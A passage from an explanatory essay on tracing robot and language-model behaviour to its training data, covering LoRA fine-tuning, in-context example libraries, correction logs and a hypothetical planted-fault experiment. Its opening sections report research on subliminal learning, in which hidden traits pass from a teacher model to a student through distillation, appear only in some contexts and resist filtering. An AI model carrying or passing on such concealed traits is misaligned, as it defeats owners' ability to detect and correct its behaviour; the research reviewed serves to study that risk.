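The rank $r$ sets how narrow the module's two matrices are, and $\alpha$ scales the change they make to the weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a module of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. When the teacher model favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with a module of rank 32, 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. Before training, it mentioned them in 8.9%. The effect disappeared when all the student's weights were trained.

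How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. When Nief and colleagues tested the rank-32 student without the instruction it had during training, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers instead of 50.4%. Someone who tests a model in only one setting could therefore miss a trait that appears in another.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that the effect occurs only under low-rank training. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) suggests that the effect is more general, demonstrating it on seven new tasks. The paper also draws on a theoretical result that if the student shares the teacher's base parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The result doesn't show that the change will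 be large enough to notice.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer doesn't require the teacher and student models to have the same starting parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture. But *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. For example, in one of the first paper's settings, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which contain more information than the words alone.

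Removing suspicious examples may not help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up work in which traits could still pass to the student when the teacher's output was a faithful paraphrase of other text. A calculation can sometimes identify examples that carry a trait when a reader can't. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* scored each example by how strongly it favoured the teacher's trait. In all six combinations of model and trait, training on high-scoring examples transferred more of the trait than training on randomly chosen ones. But the researchers knew which trait to look for, and an owner who doesn't suspect a trait can't score examples this way.

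All of this evidence comes from language models. π0.7 and π∗0.6 both started from Gemma 3, but each then trained on a large amount of other data, and nobody seems to have tested whether hidden traits passed between them. The risk may be greater for an owner who trains a LoRA module on attempts by another copy of the same robot model. Ordinary copying is a more immediate concern, because a robot that trains on another's visibly clumsy grasps can learn to grasp the same way.

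### Tracing only the fine-tuning data

An owner who can't trace the pretrained model can treat it as fixed and trace only the demonstrations they added. They compare a policy trained with a demonstration to one trained without it, starting both from the same pretrained model. The π0.5 removal experiment retrained its add-on module this way. The definition in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* also assumes that the pretraining data don't overlap with the fine-tuning set. Owners can't check this if the developer hasn't disclosed the data. If they fine-tune on a public recording that the developer also used, deleting their copy won't remove what the pretrained model learned from it. Recordings made at home after the model's release don't have this problem, unless the owner sent them to the developer.

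Tracing behaviour to demonstrations works best for behaviour that the pretrained model does not already determine, such as where this household keeps its coasters. The way the robot recognises a cup, interprets "put it down" or closes its gripper may come mostly from pretraining. Suppose the robot lets go of red cups early, and still does so after it is retrained without the demonstrations the owner suspects. The fault may come from the pretrained model or from other demonstrations. If the robot already had the fault before any fine-tuning, the pretrained model is the more likely source. This check isn't always possible, because a model may be unable to attempt the task without fine-tuning.

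π0.7 creates the opposite difficulty. It works without fine-tuning on a particular task, so an owner may have no fine-tuning set to trace.

### Showing the model examples while it works

Another option is to keep examples outside the model and put the relevant ones in its prompt. Van der Merwe and Jha (2025) did this in *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation*, where a language model helped robots slide a puck, swing a rope and roll a ball. After each attempt, the program searched a library of at most 300 examples for the 20 closest to what had just happened. Each example contained the settings of an earlier movement, the resulting error and the change that would have corrected it. The language model received these 20 examples as numbers and proposed a change for the next attempt. Most of the examples came from a computer search rather than a demonstrator, but a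 person could also supply them.

The table shows the average remaining error in four simulated tasks. Lower is better.

| Method | Puck, hidden friction and size | Puck, new targets | Rope, hidden lengths | Rope, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Average of 5 nearest examples | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Linear fit to 20 nearest examples | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
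| Language model's own knowledge | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Language model with 20 nearest examples | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The language model did better with the examples than when it relied on its own knowledge, so its success depended on them as a group. It also did better than averaging nearby examples, so the list of examples doesn't fully show how the model used them. On one puck task, the linear fit, whose trace is exact, did slightly better than the language model, so designers should check whether they need the large model.

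The owner can test whether an action depended on an example by removing the example and running the prompt again. This takes seconds and requires no retraining, but another example will take the removed one's place. The program also has to use the same version of the model with any randomness switched off. Relabelling an example may have less effect than the owner expects. Van der Merwe and Jha mention research on text tasks in which randomising the answers in the examples hardly changed the results, though in other tasks models seem to use the answers.

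Some libraries store lessons instead of examples. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, built one for language-model agents that diagnose problems in software and AI systems. After each task, the program turns failures and successful methods in the log into background knowledge, rules and reusable skills. For example, after a data-format error, it might add a rule to recheck the format. Before the next task, it puts the relevant lessons in the agent's prompt. On six kinds of task, this method did at least as well as the best of four simpler ways of prompting.

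A person can read and correct a rule like this without understanding the model. But the rule is a summary, so deleting the case behind it leaves the rule in place. The owner can trace a rule back to its cases only if the program stores a link between them. A rule's presence in the prompt also doesn't prove that the agent followed it. For a robot, "let go only when the cup touches the coaster" would be easy to trace, but the pretrained model would still determine how the robot judges that they are touching.

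### Logging what people teach after deployment

A developer can also start recording what people teach the robot on the day it is delivered, even if nobody knows where its earlier behaviour came from. In Ai and colleagues' work, for example, a person coached π0.7 through a new task with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then used these instructions to train a separate part of the system to give them automatically. On five tasks, the robot did about as well alone as with live coaching.

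If that robot opens the air fryer at the wrong time, its owner could look for the mistake in a short list of written instructions. The list wouldn't help if the robot broke the handle while opening it, because the coaching didn't include any movements.

Logging corrections to the movements themselves covers more. The update log described earlier would let an engineer retrain without one person's corrections. With RECAP, the log should also include the labels. Amin and colleagues assume that experts always correct the robot well, so their program labels every human correction as positive, even a careless one.

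They also doubt that corrections alone can fix everything. Taking control interrupts the robot, experts aren't perfectly consistent, and their corrections don't improve subtler qualities such as speed. In each round of box assembly, they combined 360 attempts that included human corrections with 600 in which the robot worked alone. A log of the corrections would therefore contain only part of what changed the robot's behaviour.

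Each round of RECAP retrains from the original pretrained model instead of continuing from the previous round. This makes it easier to retrain without a particular correction, because the starting parameters were not trained on it. But, as with Anna and Ben, the data from later attempts still came from a robot that had learned from that correction.

### Do the traceable parts suffice?

An owner arguably doesn't need to know where a fault came from. If the robot puts cups beside the coaster, the owner wants it to stop, and they can change the parts they can trace. The collar experiment supports this view, since the robot lost a bad habit without anyone explaining the habit. So does a study by Luo and colleagues, which changed how often language models refused requests by rewriting a small part of the models' fine-tuning data.

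The opposing argument is that fine-tuning examples, prompts and logs explain only the behaviour that pretraining has not already settled. A correction may hide a fault in the situations where people noticed it but leave it in place elsewhere. When Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits by retraining their models, the models kept most of them, possibly because they had learned them before fine-tuning. The rank-32 student with a preference for wolves also shows that a trait learned in fine-tuning can seem to vanish when the context changes, and a correction could be limited to certain contexts in the same way.

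Researchers could test this by planting a fault in a pretrained model. They would train two versions that differ only in whether their pretraining data include recordings of cups landing to the left of the coaster. They would then fine-tune both on the same household demonstrations, a few of which contain the same mistake. Suppose the average errors come out like this:

| Pretraining | All household demonstrations | Faulty household demonstrations removed |
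|---|---|---|
| With the fault | 5 cm | 4 cm |
| Without the fault | 1 cm | 0 cm |

In this invented result, the household demonstrations account for 1 cm of the 5 cm error, and pretraining accounts for the other 4 cm. Tracing only the household data would identify the right recordings but miss most of the cause.

The researchers would still need to test whether the owner can correct the robot. They would give both versions the same 20 corrections at one table, then test them there, with other cups, in other rooms and with different wording, and again after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. If both versions put the cup on the coaster every time, the owner could fix the fault without tracing it to pretraining. If the version with the planted fault did so only at the original table, the corrections would have hidden the fault without removing it. The researchers would have to repeat the training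 several times, because chance alone could make two robots differ by a centimetre.
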